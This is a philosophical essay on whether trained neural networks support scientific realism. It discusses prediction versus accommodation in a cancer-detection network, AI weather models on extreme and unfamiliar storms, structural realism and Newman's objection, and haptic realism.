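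Hooker and Hooker ask whether theories provide anything useful that naked predictions can't. An astronomer who knows the force that holds the solar system together can apply it at once to another planetary system. They reply that the astronomer only needs the right outputs for that system's inputs, which a good enough network would also supply. They give the same reply to the point that a theory specifies what could happen and what must happen. They leave open one possible exception, a system in which a tiny difference can change the whole form of its behaviour. A learning algorithm might miss such a change because computers round numbers off. This is a weak point in favour of theories, since computers that solve Newton's equations round numbers off too.

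Hooker and Hooker still defend realism because they think that knowing what the world contains is valuable in itself. That value is a reason to want a true theory, but it isn't evidence that anyone has one.

Hooker and Hooker imagine a Newton who never works out the law of gravitation but can train a network on astronomical data and compare its internal states for different planets and moons. They doubt that he would find the inverse-square law there. They think he would more likely find a tangle of numerical relationships, hundreds of pages long if printed, that nobody could read, though the network could use them.

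This supports anti-realism less than it seems to. Hooker and Hooker themselves call the hundreds of pages a representation of gravity, though one that people can't interpret. A prediction is naked if nobody can say what the numbers behind it stand for, but those numbers may still match something in the world. An anti-realist would also have to explain how networks could succeed without such a match.

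### Prediction and accommodation

Pizzochero and Ratti argue that networks succeed because new inputs repeat patterns that training selected the networks to handle. They reach this explanation by asking whether the outputs of networks are predictions in the philosophical sense.

In 1919 astronomers found that the Sun bends starlight by about as much as Einstein's general relativity implied. The result would have been far less impressive if Einstein had adjusted the theory to give that figure. Philosophers call a theory's success on evidence "accommodation" if the theory was designed to fit that evidence and "prediction" if it wasn't. Many of them think prediction supports a theory more strongly.

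Pizzochero and Ratti start from definitions by the philosopher Roger White. A theory that entails a fact accommodates it if someone constructed the theory to entail it, and predicts it otherwise. A theory can therefore predict something that people have known for centuries, as long as they didn't use it to build the theory.

To apply this to AI, Pizzochero and Ratti replace the theory with a trained network, and truth with correctness by an independent standard, such as a pathologist's verdict. White compares theorising to picking a theory off a library shelf. The comparison fits training rather well, since a network's design allows a vast range of possible weights and training picks one set. A network learns by induction, but once training is finished, the weights and the input determine the output, much as a theory and starting conditions entail a result. A correct output is then an accommodation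 if training selected the network to give that output for that input, and otherwise a prediction.

Pizzochero and Ratti deny that every correct output on a new input is a prediction, though this definition seems to imply it. They argue that training selects a network for capturing real patterns, in Dennett's sense, that run through many inputs, rather than for handling any single input. If a new input contains the same patterns, training has in effect already selected the network to deal with it, so the correct output is an accommodation.

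They illustrate this with a network that takes a small picture of stained lymph node tissue and outputs the probability that the tissue contains breast cancer. They trained it on up to 32,000 pictures from one Dutch hospital, Radboud University Medical Center. They tested it on Radboud slides held back from training and on 34,904 pictures from Canisius Wilhelmina Hospital, where staff prepare and stain slides differently. They measured AUC, the probability that the network rates a randomly chosen cancerous picture above a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing scores 0.5. Over five training runs, the average AUC was 0.98 at Radboud and 0.94 at Canisius.

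Pizzochero and Ratti infer that the network learned some patterns that come from how Radboud prepares slides and others that mark cancerous tissue at both hospitals. New Radboud slides contain both, so correct outputs on them are, ideally, pure accommodation. The Canisius Wilhelmina slides contain the shared patterns and others that the network was not trained on, so correct outputs on them mix accommodation with prediction. A pure prediction would require a slide that shares no patterns with the training data, and a correct output on such a slide would be luck.

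### Whether the argument also applies to Einstein

If predictions succeed reliably only when new cases share some pattern with known ones, then perhaps no scientist has ever made a prediction without relying on familiar patterns either. Einstein knew a good deal about gravity before 1915, and the bending of starlight depends on some of the same gravitational structure as the facts he already knew.

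Pizzochero and Ratti reply that Einstein required his theory to satisfy principles about gravity and motion as well as fit the data. One was the equivalence principle, roughly that nobody in a small closed room can distinguish gravity from acceleration. Another was that the laws of physics should take the same form in any system of coordinates. These principles fix part of what general relativity implies about starlight, and that part is prediction-like. By contrast, only the training data and general-purpose design choices constrain a network, so its outputs on new inputs depend almost entirely on patterns from that data.

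The difference identified in the reply is real but not sharp. The equivalence principle itself owes much to the observation that all bodies fall at the same rate, so it came partly from data, though not data about starlight. Some networks also have knowledge of their subject built in, as AlphaFold2 has some of the geometry of space. If the reply is right, networks with more physics built in should cope better with unfamiliar conditions, which can be tested.

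### The prediction score

Since most outputs are mixtures, Pizzochero and Ratti try to measure how much prediction each one contains. Just before its final step, the cancer network places every picture at a point in a 512-dimensional activation space, and they rescale these points to lie at a distance of 1 from the origin. For a new picture $x$ they find the $k$ training pictures with the nearest points and define the prediction score as

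$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert z(x) - z(x_j)\rVert$$

where $z(x)$ is the point for $x$ and $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the nearest training pictures. The score is the average distance to these neighbours, divided by $\sqrt{2}$. No activation is negative, so no two points can be further apart than $\sqrt{2}$, and the score runs from 0 (pure accommodation) to 1 (pure prediction).

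With ten neighbours, the median score for pictures from Canisius Wilhelmina was 0.11 when the network was right and 0.19 when it was wrong. Nine in ten correct outputs scored below 0.21. With 100 neighbours, the score for correct outputs had a rank correlation of −0.85 with the network's confidence, so the further a picture lay from the training data, the less confident the network tended to be. Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that networks succeed where the patterns from training recur and do much worse elsewhere.

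That may well be true, but the score is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because it measures the distance between pictures in the network's internal representation. Suppose the network had learned exactly what distinguishes cancerous tissue and ignored the staining. Pictures from another hospital would then be close to the training pictures in that representation and get low scores, however different they looked. The scores are consistent with this. With 1,000 neighbours, the median score for correct outputs was 0.18 on new Radboud pictures and 0.19 on pictures from the other hospital. Pizzochero and Ratti take this similarity as a further sign of accommodation, but a realist would expect it too.

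The correlation between the network's confidence and a picture's distance from its neighbours also results partly from how the training pictures are arranged and how the network computes its output. The training pictures form two dense arcs, one for each diagnosis, with a gap between them. The network's last step is a weighted sum of the 512 activations, so its confidence is lowest somewhere in that gap, which is also where a picture is furthest from its neighbours. Mistakes are probably most common there for the same reason.

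Pizzochero and Ratti repeated the measurement on a much larger network, ESM-2, a protein language model from Meta with 650 million weights. They took 300 proteins that a curated database added in 2026, about five years after the cutoff of ESM-2's training data, hid 15% of the amino acids in each, and had the network fill them in. The median score of the 5,583 correct outputs was 0.17 with ten neighbours. For comparison they used a sample of 10,000 older sequences, and using the full training set would have lowered the scores further.

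This is good evidence that a protein newly added to a database may still be familiar to a network, since most new proteins are related to old ones. It can't show which outputs were predictions, because each protein gets a single score that covers both its correct and incorrect amino acids.

### The dilemma for the no-miracles argument

Pizzochero and Ratti use this against the no-miracles argument for AI. Rowbottom and colleagues count a network as successful if it makes novel predictions. If that means predictions in White's sense, networks almost never make them, so even an accurate network is unlikely to succeed, contrary to the argument's first premise. If it means correct outputs under distribution shift, networks do succeed, but mostly by accommodation. Selection then explains their success, which would not be a miracle even if the networks were inaccurate.

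The trouble with this dilemma is that the no-miracles argument doesn't depend on the word "prediction". It needs a kind of success that would be unlikely if the network were inaccurate. A network that relied only on Radboud's staining would probably have done far worse than 0.94 at a hospital that stains its slides differently, so the result there counts against that possibility, whether or not one calls it accommodation. Pizzochero and Ratti accept this much, since they count correct outputs after a shift as evidence that a network has captured patterns in its target. (The shift here was a modest one, between two Dutch hospitals that use the same basic stains.)

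Selection does not remove the need for a match with the world either. On Pizzochero and Ratti's account, the cancer network succeeds at Canisius Wilhelmina because training selected it on patterns that the tissue there also has. This explanation requires the network to have captured a pattern that the tissue contains. Selection explains only how the match came about, as in Leplin's tennis example.

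However, the explanation may require only a very shallow match. At Radboud, matching the staining would have worked as well as matching the cancer. The anti-realist can therefore accept that successful networks match something but deny that it is anything deeper than a recurring regularity. Making progress requires looking at cases where the surface regularities stop holding but the underlying mechanism still operates.

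### Weather models in unfamiliar conditions

Traditional weather models calculate forecasts by stepping equations of atmospheric motion forward in time. AI weather models learn from records of past weather, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction that combines observations with a physics-based model. The equations still hold on record-breaking days, but the learned patterns may not.

In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) ran four experiments on the AI model Pangu-Weather. They started from a seasonal average of the atmosphere, which is smoother than any real day, and disturbed it in one place. The effects spread outwards at limited speeds, much as they would in the real atmosphere. Hakim and Masanam had expected effects to appear all over the globe at once, because nothing in training had forced Pangu-Weather to limit how fast they spread.

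One experiment began with an area of low pressure in the middle of the atmosphere, without the winds that normally circle it. After an hour, air was moving towards the low at about 5 metres per second. The wind then turned clockwise, as the Earth's rotation should make it do in the Northern Hemisphere, and after six hours it was blowing almost entirely around the low instead of into it. Another experiment began with low-pressure systems of different strengths in the tropical Atlantic. Weak ones did not develop, but those deeper than about 5 hectopascals (a hectopascal is roughly a thousandth of an atmosphere) grew into hurricanes. Removing the water vapour from a system that had grown rapidly made it decay.

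The training data contain no days without water vapour over the tropical Atlantic, so Pangu-Weather can't have got this right by recalling a similar day. It could have relied on smaller regularities that do recur in the data, such as the way storms weaken in dry air. But if these count as "familiar patterns", a network could learn only familiar patterns and still learn some of the atmosphere's dynamics. The results are qualitative, though. Hakim and Masanam did not run the same experiments on a physics-based model, so it's unclear how closely Pangu-Weather's numbers would match that model's.

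### Training without the strongest storms

Researchers can choose what is unfamiliar to a model by leaving it out of the training data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies, describes an early case. In 2019, Scher and Messori trained a network on the Lorenz system, three short equations whose solutions trace a butterfly-shaped figure. The network reproduced the figure almost perfectly when trained on all of it. When they left out part of the figure, the network did very badly on that part, even though the same equations govern the whole figure.

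Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did the same with a real weather model, FourCastNet. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They created one by deleting every training example with a pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, so this removed roughly those of Categories 3 to 5. It also removed a quarter of the data, so they trained control versions with a random quarter deleted instead and all major cyclones kept. They then tested all versions on 20 cyclones of Category 5, the strongest class.

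The controls forecast these storms fairly well, but in the versions trained without strong cyclones, intensification slowed sharply near 988 hectopascals. Pressure barely fell below 980, although a Category 5 storm in these data is below 970. When Sun and colleagues started the forecast after a storm had already passed the threshold, the model predicted that it would weaken towards the range in the training data. These versions still matched the controls on storm tracks, weaker cyclones and average global accuracy, so ordinary scores did not reveal the failure.

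Other results from the same study indicate what kind of pattern the model had learned. The reduced training data still contained plenty of pressures below 988 hectopascals in storms outside the tropics, but these didn't help, probably because such storms get their energy and combine wind and pressure differently. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. When Sun and colleagues removed these cyclones from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the model forecast Category 5 storms there much better than when they were removed everywhere. This fits Pizzochero and Ratti's account closely, because success depended on whether the training data contained the same kind of storm, and neither a familiar pressure nor an unfamiliar ocean made much difference by itself.

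The model also did without an important piece of physics. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds around a cyclone roughly satisfy

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV$$

where $r$ is the distance from the centre, $V$ the speed of the wind around it, $Z$ the height of a surface of equal pressure, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $f$ a number that depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure, and the right side is the outward effect of the circling and of the Earth's rotation. The cyclones in ERA5 obey this balance. FourCastNet's did not within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even when the training data included strong storms. It could therefore forecast how deep a storm would get while misrepresenting how its winds and pressures fit together.

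If Pizzochero and Ratti are right about general relativity, built-in physics should help here. *FAST-ML* (2026) describes a hybrid of physics and machine learning that trained only on North Atlantic storms and then forecast storms in the eastern Pacific. The hybrid forecast peak winds of 102 knots for Hurricane Flossie, close to the observed 105, while the AI model FNV3 forecast only 79. For Hurricane Carlotta, the hybrid forecast 89 knots against an observed 80. These results are encouraging, but individual storms are weak evidence, and FourCastNet transferred some of its skill between oceans without built-in physics. Repeating Sun and colleagues' deletion experiment with a hybrid model would be a stronger test.

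FourCastNet is an early model, and Sun and colleagues only speculate that their result holds for others. StormGen, a rainfall model, is a partial counterexample. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports that StormGen was trained without the 96 most extreme storms in its data but still generated storms in the excluded range of duration and intensity. Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017, was among the excluded storms. But StormGen received the start of each storm's rainfall and an instruction to produce an extreme storm, which is an easier task than predicting one from the state of the atmosphere.

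### Record-breaking weather

A record-breaking day seems unfamiliar by definition. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected cases from 2018 and 2020 in which a place broke its 1979–2017 record for that month, including 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone. The AI models GraphCast and FuXi mostly beat the leading European physics-based model on temperature overall, but they did worse on the records, as did Pangu-Weather. The AI models forecast too few records, and their underestimates grew with the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to an "implicit cap" near the most extreme value in the training data.

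Part of this effect comes from how the AI models are trained, so it is weaker support than it looks for the view that networks only repeat the past. These models issue a single forecast, and training them to minimise squared error makes that forecast an average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of 42 °C and otherwise it will be 36 °C. A model with exactly the right probabilities would forecast 36.6 °C, which is more than five degrees too low if the hot day arrives. Testing such a model only on days that turned out extreme will therefore always make it look bad. The physics-based model simulates one possible future instead of averaging, so it does not have this disadvantage.

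A fairer comparison uses ensembles, sets of forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two AI systems with a physics-based ensemble on heat records from 2022, and the AI systems did better, reversing the earlier ranking. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, 39–45% of the records were hotter than anything in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. Wessel and colleagues add that AI models may still have trouble extrapolating, but not enough to make their heat forecasts worse than the physics-based ones.

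In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four AI ensembles on events further past the old records. Two days ahead, their advantage over the physics-based ensemble for heat grew from 18–34% at the old record to 55–62% at a threshold two standard deviations (of the yearly extremes) above it. But only 28 cases passed that threshold, and most of the gain came from days that stayed below it, because the physics-based ensemble forecast such heat about eight times too often. In the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2 did about 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble. The results for cold are better evidence, because all four AI systems did better than the physics-based ensemble on the extreme events that occurred. The results for wind were mixed.

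A local record may also resemble events elsewhere in a global model's training data, as Van Velthoven and colleagues point out. Two AI models forecast Dubai's extreme rainfall of 2024 up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice as heavy as the most extreme event in the training data for that region. Messori and colleagues report the explanation that similar storms had happened elsewhere. The same caution applies to *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), which tested three AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones and found that the operational ones improved the forecasts in several respects. Strong cyclones had not been removed from their training data, so this success does not conflict with Sun and colleagues' result.

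AI weather models have forecast local records, familiar kinds of storm in new places and realistic responses to artificial disturbances. Nobody has yet shown that they can forecast a tropical cyclone much stronger than any in their training data. This supports Pizzochero and Ratti's claim that success depends on patterns in the training data, but those patterns can be general enough to cover conditions that look new to a forecaster.

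Some of the patterns that recur are quirks of the data rather than features of the atmosphere. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that AI models usually get both their training data and their starting conditions from physics-based models. Wessel and colleagues compared ERA5 with a second reconstruction, which European forecasters use to start their forecasts. Only about half of the record-breaking heat cases in ERA5 for 2022 also appear in the second reconstruction. A version of the AI model GenCast trained on ERA5 beat the physics-based ensemble when ERA5 was the standard but came last when the other reconstruction was. In effect, it had learned some of ERA5's quirks, as the cancer network may have learned Radboud's staining. The nearest equivalent of a second hospital is a set of 5,778 weather stations, whose readings neither AI system in the main comparison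 had trained on directly. At those stations, 50–52% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. The AI systems still had an advantage, though a smaller one than against the reconstruction.

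## The view that networks capture structure and nothing more

A network that captures a pattern in its target gets something right, even if it gets nothing right about what the target is made of. Similarly, structural realists think that successful scientific theories get the structure of the world right even when the theories are wrong about what has that structure.

The philosopher John Worrall revived this view in 1989 with a case from the history of optics. In the 1820s, Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light glass reflects. He took light to be a vibration in the ether, an elastic medium that physicists believed to fill all of space. Suppose light strikes the glass at an angle $i$ from the perpendicular and bends to an angle $r$ inside it. Fresnel's equations for the share of light that bounces back are

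$$R_\perp = \frac{\sin^2(i-r)}{\sin^2(i+r)}, \qquad R_\parallel = \frac{\tan^2(i-r)}{\tan^2(i+r)}$$

where $R_\perp$ applies to light that vibrates at right angles to the plane containing the rays, and $R_\parallel$ to light that vibrates within that plane. For ordinary glass and light arriving at 45°, they give 9.2% and 0.8%.

The ether does not exist, and Laudan included it in his list of counterexamples to realism. In James Clerk Maxwell's later theory, light consists of oscillating electric and magnetic fields, which physicists eventually concluded need no medium. Yet Fresnel's two equations also follow from Maxwell's theory and give the same percentages. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about what vibrates but right about how the incoming, reflected and transmitted light relate to one another, so his success was no miracle.

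Equations rarely survive this neatly, as Worrall acknowledged. More often the old equations approximate the new ones, as Newton's approximate Einstein's at low speeds. Psillos also objects that more than the equations survived. Fresnel derived his equations partly from the conservation of energy, a claim about what light does physically, and Maxwell's theory keeps that claim. If Psillos is right, Fresnel's success depended partly on something more than structure.

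### All we can know, or all there is

Worrall claims that science lets us know only the relations light enters into, though light may also have a nature of its own. The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross went further in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go* and claimed that structure is all there is. One of their main reasons is that, in quantum physics, exchanging two electrons doesn't produce a new physical state, so it is hard to argue that each electron has an identity beyond its relations. Critics reply that a relation needs things to relate, just as a marriage needs two people. Ladyman and Ross answer that people can still talk about objects, provided they mean real patterns in roughly Dennett's sense.

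The difference matters when a network seems to be missing something. Suppose a network predicts protein shapes using only relations among amino acids. On Worrall's view, it has missed what amino acids are in themselves, though human science has missed that too. Ladyman and Ross hold that there is nothing beyond structure for it to miss.

### Why networks look like a good case

Laudan argued that the central terms of a successful theory can refer to nothing, as "ether" did. A trained network has weights and activations instead of such terms. AlphaFold2, for example, has no word for a chemical bond that could turn out to refer to nothing. Anything its weights and activations capture about proteins, they capture through their relations to each other.

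Neither a unit's place in the list nor the size of its activation means anything by itself, much as it means nothing to ask which electron is which. In a network with a single layer between input and output, swapping two units, along with their weights and constants, leaves every output the same. Rescaling a unit can also leave the output unchanged. With the most common nonlinear function, which turns negative numbers into zero, doubling the weights and the constant that feed a unit doubles its activation, and halving the weights that lead out of it cancels the effect on the output.

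A network is pure structure only between its inputs and outputs, because people decide what the inputs and outputs stand for. For example, one input number may stand for the pressure over Lisbon and one output for tomorrow's temperature there, and swapping those numbers with others would ruin the forecast.

According to *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation*, a similar observation underlies doubts about whether networks can represent anything the way scientific models do. A network's internal structure seems to lack the conceptual richness that people need to draw conclusions about parts of the target from parts of the model. A structural realist can accept this observation without sharing the doubts, because structural realism holds that concepts such as "ether" were never what made a theory succeed.

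### Modal structure

In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and the philosopher Ryan Nefdt apply these ideas to the networks behind chatbots. They argue that language models can capture the "modal structure" of language. The modal structure of a subject is, roughly, what can, must or would happen in it. They use the term to cover causes, mechanisms, laws and statistical regularities, so a model can capture some modal structure without capturing any causes.

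They illustrate this with astronomy. A geocentric model wrongly puts the Earth at the centre, but it predicts planetary positions well because it encodes regularities that continue. Kepler's model puts Venus inside the Earth's orbit around the Sun, so Venus must show a full set of phases, like the Moon. Newton's model adds a force, which implies that Mercury's orbit is not exactly an ellipse.

Ladyman and Nefdt suggest that language models lie somewhere between Kepler's model and Ptolemy's geocentric one, which lasted more than a thousand years. They think a language model is a good model of the texts it trained on and a decent model of language learning under artificial conditions. They are cautiously optimistic that it is also a model of language itself, partly because of tests of grammar. In 2016 the linguist Tal Linzen and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a verb should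 be singular or plural. It was right 99% of the time, and 82% of the time with up to four distracting nouns between subject and verb. Ladyman and Nefdt think we can accept such evidence without a finished theory of language, since physicists had precise thermometers decades before they had a successful theory of temperature.

At its weakest, Ladyman and Nefdt's claim is close to true by definition. They say that text must have modal structure, because otherwise nobody could predict it, and that this is what they mean by the term. By that standard, the quadratic rule for the Earth's orbit captures modal structure too. The more interesting claim is that some models capture more of this structure than others, but predictive accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model captures. Ladyman and Nefdt note that Tycho Brahe's system, in which the Sun circles the Earth, was as accurate as Copernicus's.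 They accept that successful prediction does not imply an accurate representation of modal structure, though they add that realists take persistent success as a sign of one.

Structuralists also point out that scientific models are usually approximate and incomplete, and often contain parts that represent nothing. This is true, but it makes it hard to say what would count against the claim that a network captures real structure. FourCastNet forecast how deep a storm would get, but its forecast violated the balance between the storm's winds and pressures. A structuralist can say that it captured part of the atmosphere's structure, but one could say that of almost any model that works.

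It is also unclear which structure in a network is supposed to match the world. In *The Modelling Structure of AI-Based Science*, Ratti, Ladyman and Termine (2026) describe machine-learning models as technical artifacts with five levels of abstraction, and use these levels to explain what the models can represent. If a network has several levels, a claim about its structure is incomplete until someone says which level it concerns.

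Researchers who work on networks may not think they are discovering structure. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu 2025) classifies five papers by whether they treat a network's components as things in their own right, whether they treat structure as discovered or imposed, and, if discovered, whether they treat it as empirical or purely mathematical. It classifies none of the papers as structural realist and three as "structural idealist", meaning that they treat structures as something people impose on experience to organise it and make predictions. This is weak evidence about the field, since one person both chose and classified the papers, and researchers' assumptions don't determine what networks do. But structural idealism is a serious alternative. For example, AlphaFold2's designers built geometry into the network, so the network did not discover that geometry.

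### Whether grammar is in the language or in the head

The sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" has a plural verb because its subject is "keys", although the noun nearest the verb, "cabinet", is singular. Futrell and Mahowald (2025) report in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* that the language model GPT-2 gives the correct verb a higher probability than the wrong one in all but a few sentences of this kind. Researchers have to compare two versions of the same sentence because a sentence's probability also depends on how common its words are. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" about 64 times the probability of "The ancient crustaceans expired", which uses rarer words.

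Nobody gave GPT-2 the concept of a grammatical subject, and the processes behind its choice of verb are probably messy. Futrell and Mahowald argue that grammatical structure is still a real pattern in Dennett's sense, in people and networks alike. They borrow Dennett's story of aliens who predict human behaviour perfectly from atomic physics. The aliens can calculate that a certain clump of atoms will move towards a coffee shop, but they don't know that people want coffee, so they miss a far shorter description that also works for other people and other shops. Likewise, a complete account of GPT-2's activations would leave out what thousands of its correct verbs have in common. Nefdt had already described grammars similarly, as collections of rules that compress the patterns of a language, in a 2023 essay for Oxford University Press.

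This also suggests why language models work. Predicting the next word well requires a compressed summary of the words so far, and if grammar is part of the best summary, training should tend to find it. Futrell and Mahowald borrow a comparison from the scientist Stephen Wolfram. The decimal expansion of 3227/555 is 5.8144144…, with 144 repeating forever, so anyone who notices the repetition can work out that the millionth decimal digit is a 4 without calculating the others.

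Some linguists object that a large network can learn to approximate anything, so its success would reveal no more about language than epicycles, the circles upon circles of ancient astronomy, revealed about the planets. Futrell, Mahowald and others have some evidence against this. They trained networks with GPT-2's design on English and on altered versions of English that were equally predictable overall but followed rules unlike those of any human language. Every altered version was harder for the networks to learn. In a commentary published with Futrell and Mahowald's article, Elliot Murphy and colleagues reply that this study did not compare rules based on counting words with rules based on phrases, the contrast that matters most to them. The networks do seem to learn some language-like patterns more easily, but the study doesn't show that this is true of the kind of phrase structure that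 many linguists consider essential.

Nefdt and Ladyman, in another commentary, welcome the idea of real patterns but ask whether this one is in what people say and write or in how they think. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky study the mind and regard speech as indirect evidence about it. A language model trained only on text might capture the pattern in the text and share very little with the minds that produced it.

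Nefdt and Ladyman also suspect that Futrell and Mahowald have reversed the levels. One of Dennett's main examples of real patterns is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules produce "gliders", five-cell shapes that move diagonally across the grid. In the game, simple rules at the bottom produce complex patterns above them, whereas Futrell and Mahowald put simple grammar at the top and messy circuits at the bottom. If language resembles the Game of Life, grammar may be more like the game's underlying rules than like a glider.

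Futrell and Mahowald (2026) answer in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that beliefs are a better comparison. Most people believe the moon is not made of cheese, even if they have never thought about it, so probably nothing in their heads consistently corresponds to this belief. The concept of belief still helps predict what people do. Futrell and Mahowald think grammatical structure is real in the same way, whether or not it matches any single mechanism in a brain or network.

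This is a good reply about the levels, since a simple pattern can have messy causes, but it does less to show where the pattern is. If a pattern in behaviour is enough, people and networks can share a grammar while producing their sentences in entirely different ways. The computational linguist Philip Resnik makes this point with sharks and dolphins, which face similar problems in catching prey, though sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald respond that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from studying sharks. They probably would, but they would be wrong to infer from a shark's success that it uses echoes.

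### Newman's objection

In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. A year later the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that we would then know almost nothing about that world. His objection applies to anyone who claims that the world has a certain structure without saying which relations make it up.

Draw four dots, number them, and add some arbitrary arrows: from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, from 3 to 1 and from 3 to 4. Then take any four objects, such as a spoon, the Moon, a cat and the Eiffel Tower. The structural claim is that there is some relation among these objects that follows the pattern of the arrows. One can prove it as follows:

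1. Pair the dots with the objects in any order, say 1 with the spoon, 2 with the Moon, 3 with the cat and 4 with the Eiffel Tower.
2. Rewrite the arrows as ordered pairs: (spoon, Moon), (Moon, cat), (cat, spoon) and (cat, Eiffel Tower).
3. In standard logic, any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation, so this set is a relation among the four objects.
4. It has exactly the structure of the diagram, so the claim is true.

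The proof would work for any other diagram. Four objects form 16 ordered pairs, including each object paired with itself, so there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ ways to draw the arrows, and the same four objects satisfy all of them. The claim could fail only if there were fewer than four objects. If we learn only structure in this sense from science, we learn only that the world contains enough things. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

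The same argument applies to a weather network, with the relations among its activations in place of the diagram and the molecules of the atmosphere in place of the four objects. There are more than enough molecules, so some relation among them has the same structure as the activations. This is also true of an untrained network with random weights. Merely sharing structure with the target therefore can't explain why one network succeeds and another fails.

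A structuralist could answer that a network's inputs and outputs have fixed meanings, so the claim would be that some hidden relations in the world both match the network's interior and connect its inputs to the right outputs. But the philosophers William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman argued in 1985 that the corresponding reply barely helps with scientific theories. If a theory's observable predictions are right, suitable relations among unobservable things must exist as long as there are enough of those things. For networks, the structuralist would then be claiming little more than that the network predicts well, which instrumentalists already accept.

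### What the repairs cost

To avoid this result, structuralists have to say which relations count. They could restrict the claim to natural relations, which correspond to real divisions in the world. "Heavier than" would presumably qualify, and the list that starts with a spoon and the Moon would not. But someone who knows which relations are natural knows more than structure. Newman anticipated this kind of reply and thought it absurd to treat the importance of a relation as a basic, unanalysable feature of the world. In practice, researchers judging networks would probably also take their list of natural relations from existing science, so they might dismiss a network that relied on a real pattern nobody had noticed.

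Structuralists could instead count only causal or modal relations, as Ladyman and Nefdt's approach suggests. Moving the spoon doesn't affect the Moon, but changing "keys" to "key" changes which verb an English speaker will choose, so the claim about a network becomes substantial. However, a diagram of arrows doesn't show which arrows are causal and which are arbitrary, so Worrall could no longer say that structure is all we know. This is less of a problem for Ladyman and Ross, who always held that the world's structure is modal. But they then need to explain what makes a structure physical and not merely mathematical, and they decline to do so. Counting only causal or modal relations also requires evidence from altered targets, as in the tests by Masters and colleagues, because correct predictions alone aren't enough.

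One restriction for networks is to count only the relations they use to produce their outputs. The philosopher Raphaël Millière, in his commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, considers a problem much like Newman's. If researchers may match a network's states to the steps of a procedure in any way they like, they can make any network fit any procedure. His preferred test, an interchange intervention, resembles Harding's test of copying activations from one input to another. If researchers copy the activations that seem to encode grammatical number from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject, the network should switch from "is" to "are", and do so across many sentences.

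A contrived match could still pass this test, so Millière adds two restrictions, following work by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. Researchers should allow only fairly simple ways of matching activations to steps, and the procedure should also predict what the network does under new interventions and on unfamiliar inputs. But preferring simple matches means judging which relations are natural, and the requirement about new interventions is modal, so these restrictions bring back the problems of the other repairs. Futrell and Mahowald are less confident than Millière that such tests will identify one procedure as the real one, partly because overly flexible methods can find structure that isn't there.

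Even a clean result from an interchange intervention can show only which internal relations affect the outputs, not what those relations correspond to in the world. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks what a model could represent, on an account based on structural correspondence, if its inputs, outputs and training data are all text. The activations that switch "is" to "are" might correspond to how many keys are on the table, or only to how English writers use plural endings. Both correspondences can have the same structure, so something besides structure has to determine which one the network represents, such as the task that training selected it for or its users' purposes.

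## The view that representation depends on how people use a model

On the fourth view, what a network represents depends on how people use it. A line on a map stands for a road because travellers read it that way. Likewise, a model represents something only if people can use it to reason about that thing. If so, a successful model may partly reflect its users' purposes, and a network whose inner workings nobody can understand may not be a scientific representation.

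### Haptic realism

In *The Brain Abstracted*, Chirimuuta (2024) argues that neuroscientists succeed by simplifying the brain for practical ends. A human brain has around 85 billion neurons, each synapse may contain more than 2,000 kinds of protein, and all of it keeps changing. Nobody could understand a theory that included everything. Scientists therefore ignore most differences, hold conditions fixed and look for regularities that are useful to them.

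Chirimuuta prefers to compare knowledge to touch. To find out how hard a melon is and where best to cut it, you have to tap it and turn it over. What you learn is about a real melon, but it depends on how you handled it and what you wanted it for. Realists tend to compare knowledge to sight instead, as if a theory were a picture of something that would look the same with nobody there. Chirimuuta calls her view haptic realism, from the word for active touch. It is a form of realism because it accepts a world beyond the scientist, but unlike scientific realism, it denies that scientists can subtract their own contribution and know things as they are apart from it.

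Chirimuuta combines this with what she calls formal idealism. Aristotle thought that the form of a pine tree, which makes it a pine tree, is there in nature whether or not anyone knows it, whereas Kant thought that the mind gives form to the material that the senses supply. Chirimuuta applies Kant's idea to scientific models, whose tidy regularities she calls "ideal patterns". These patterns come from both the brain and the scientist's work, and nobody should assume that they exist without that work. But scientists can't impose whatever pattern they like, because most simplifications of a given system are useless.

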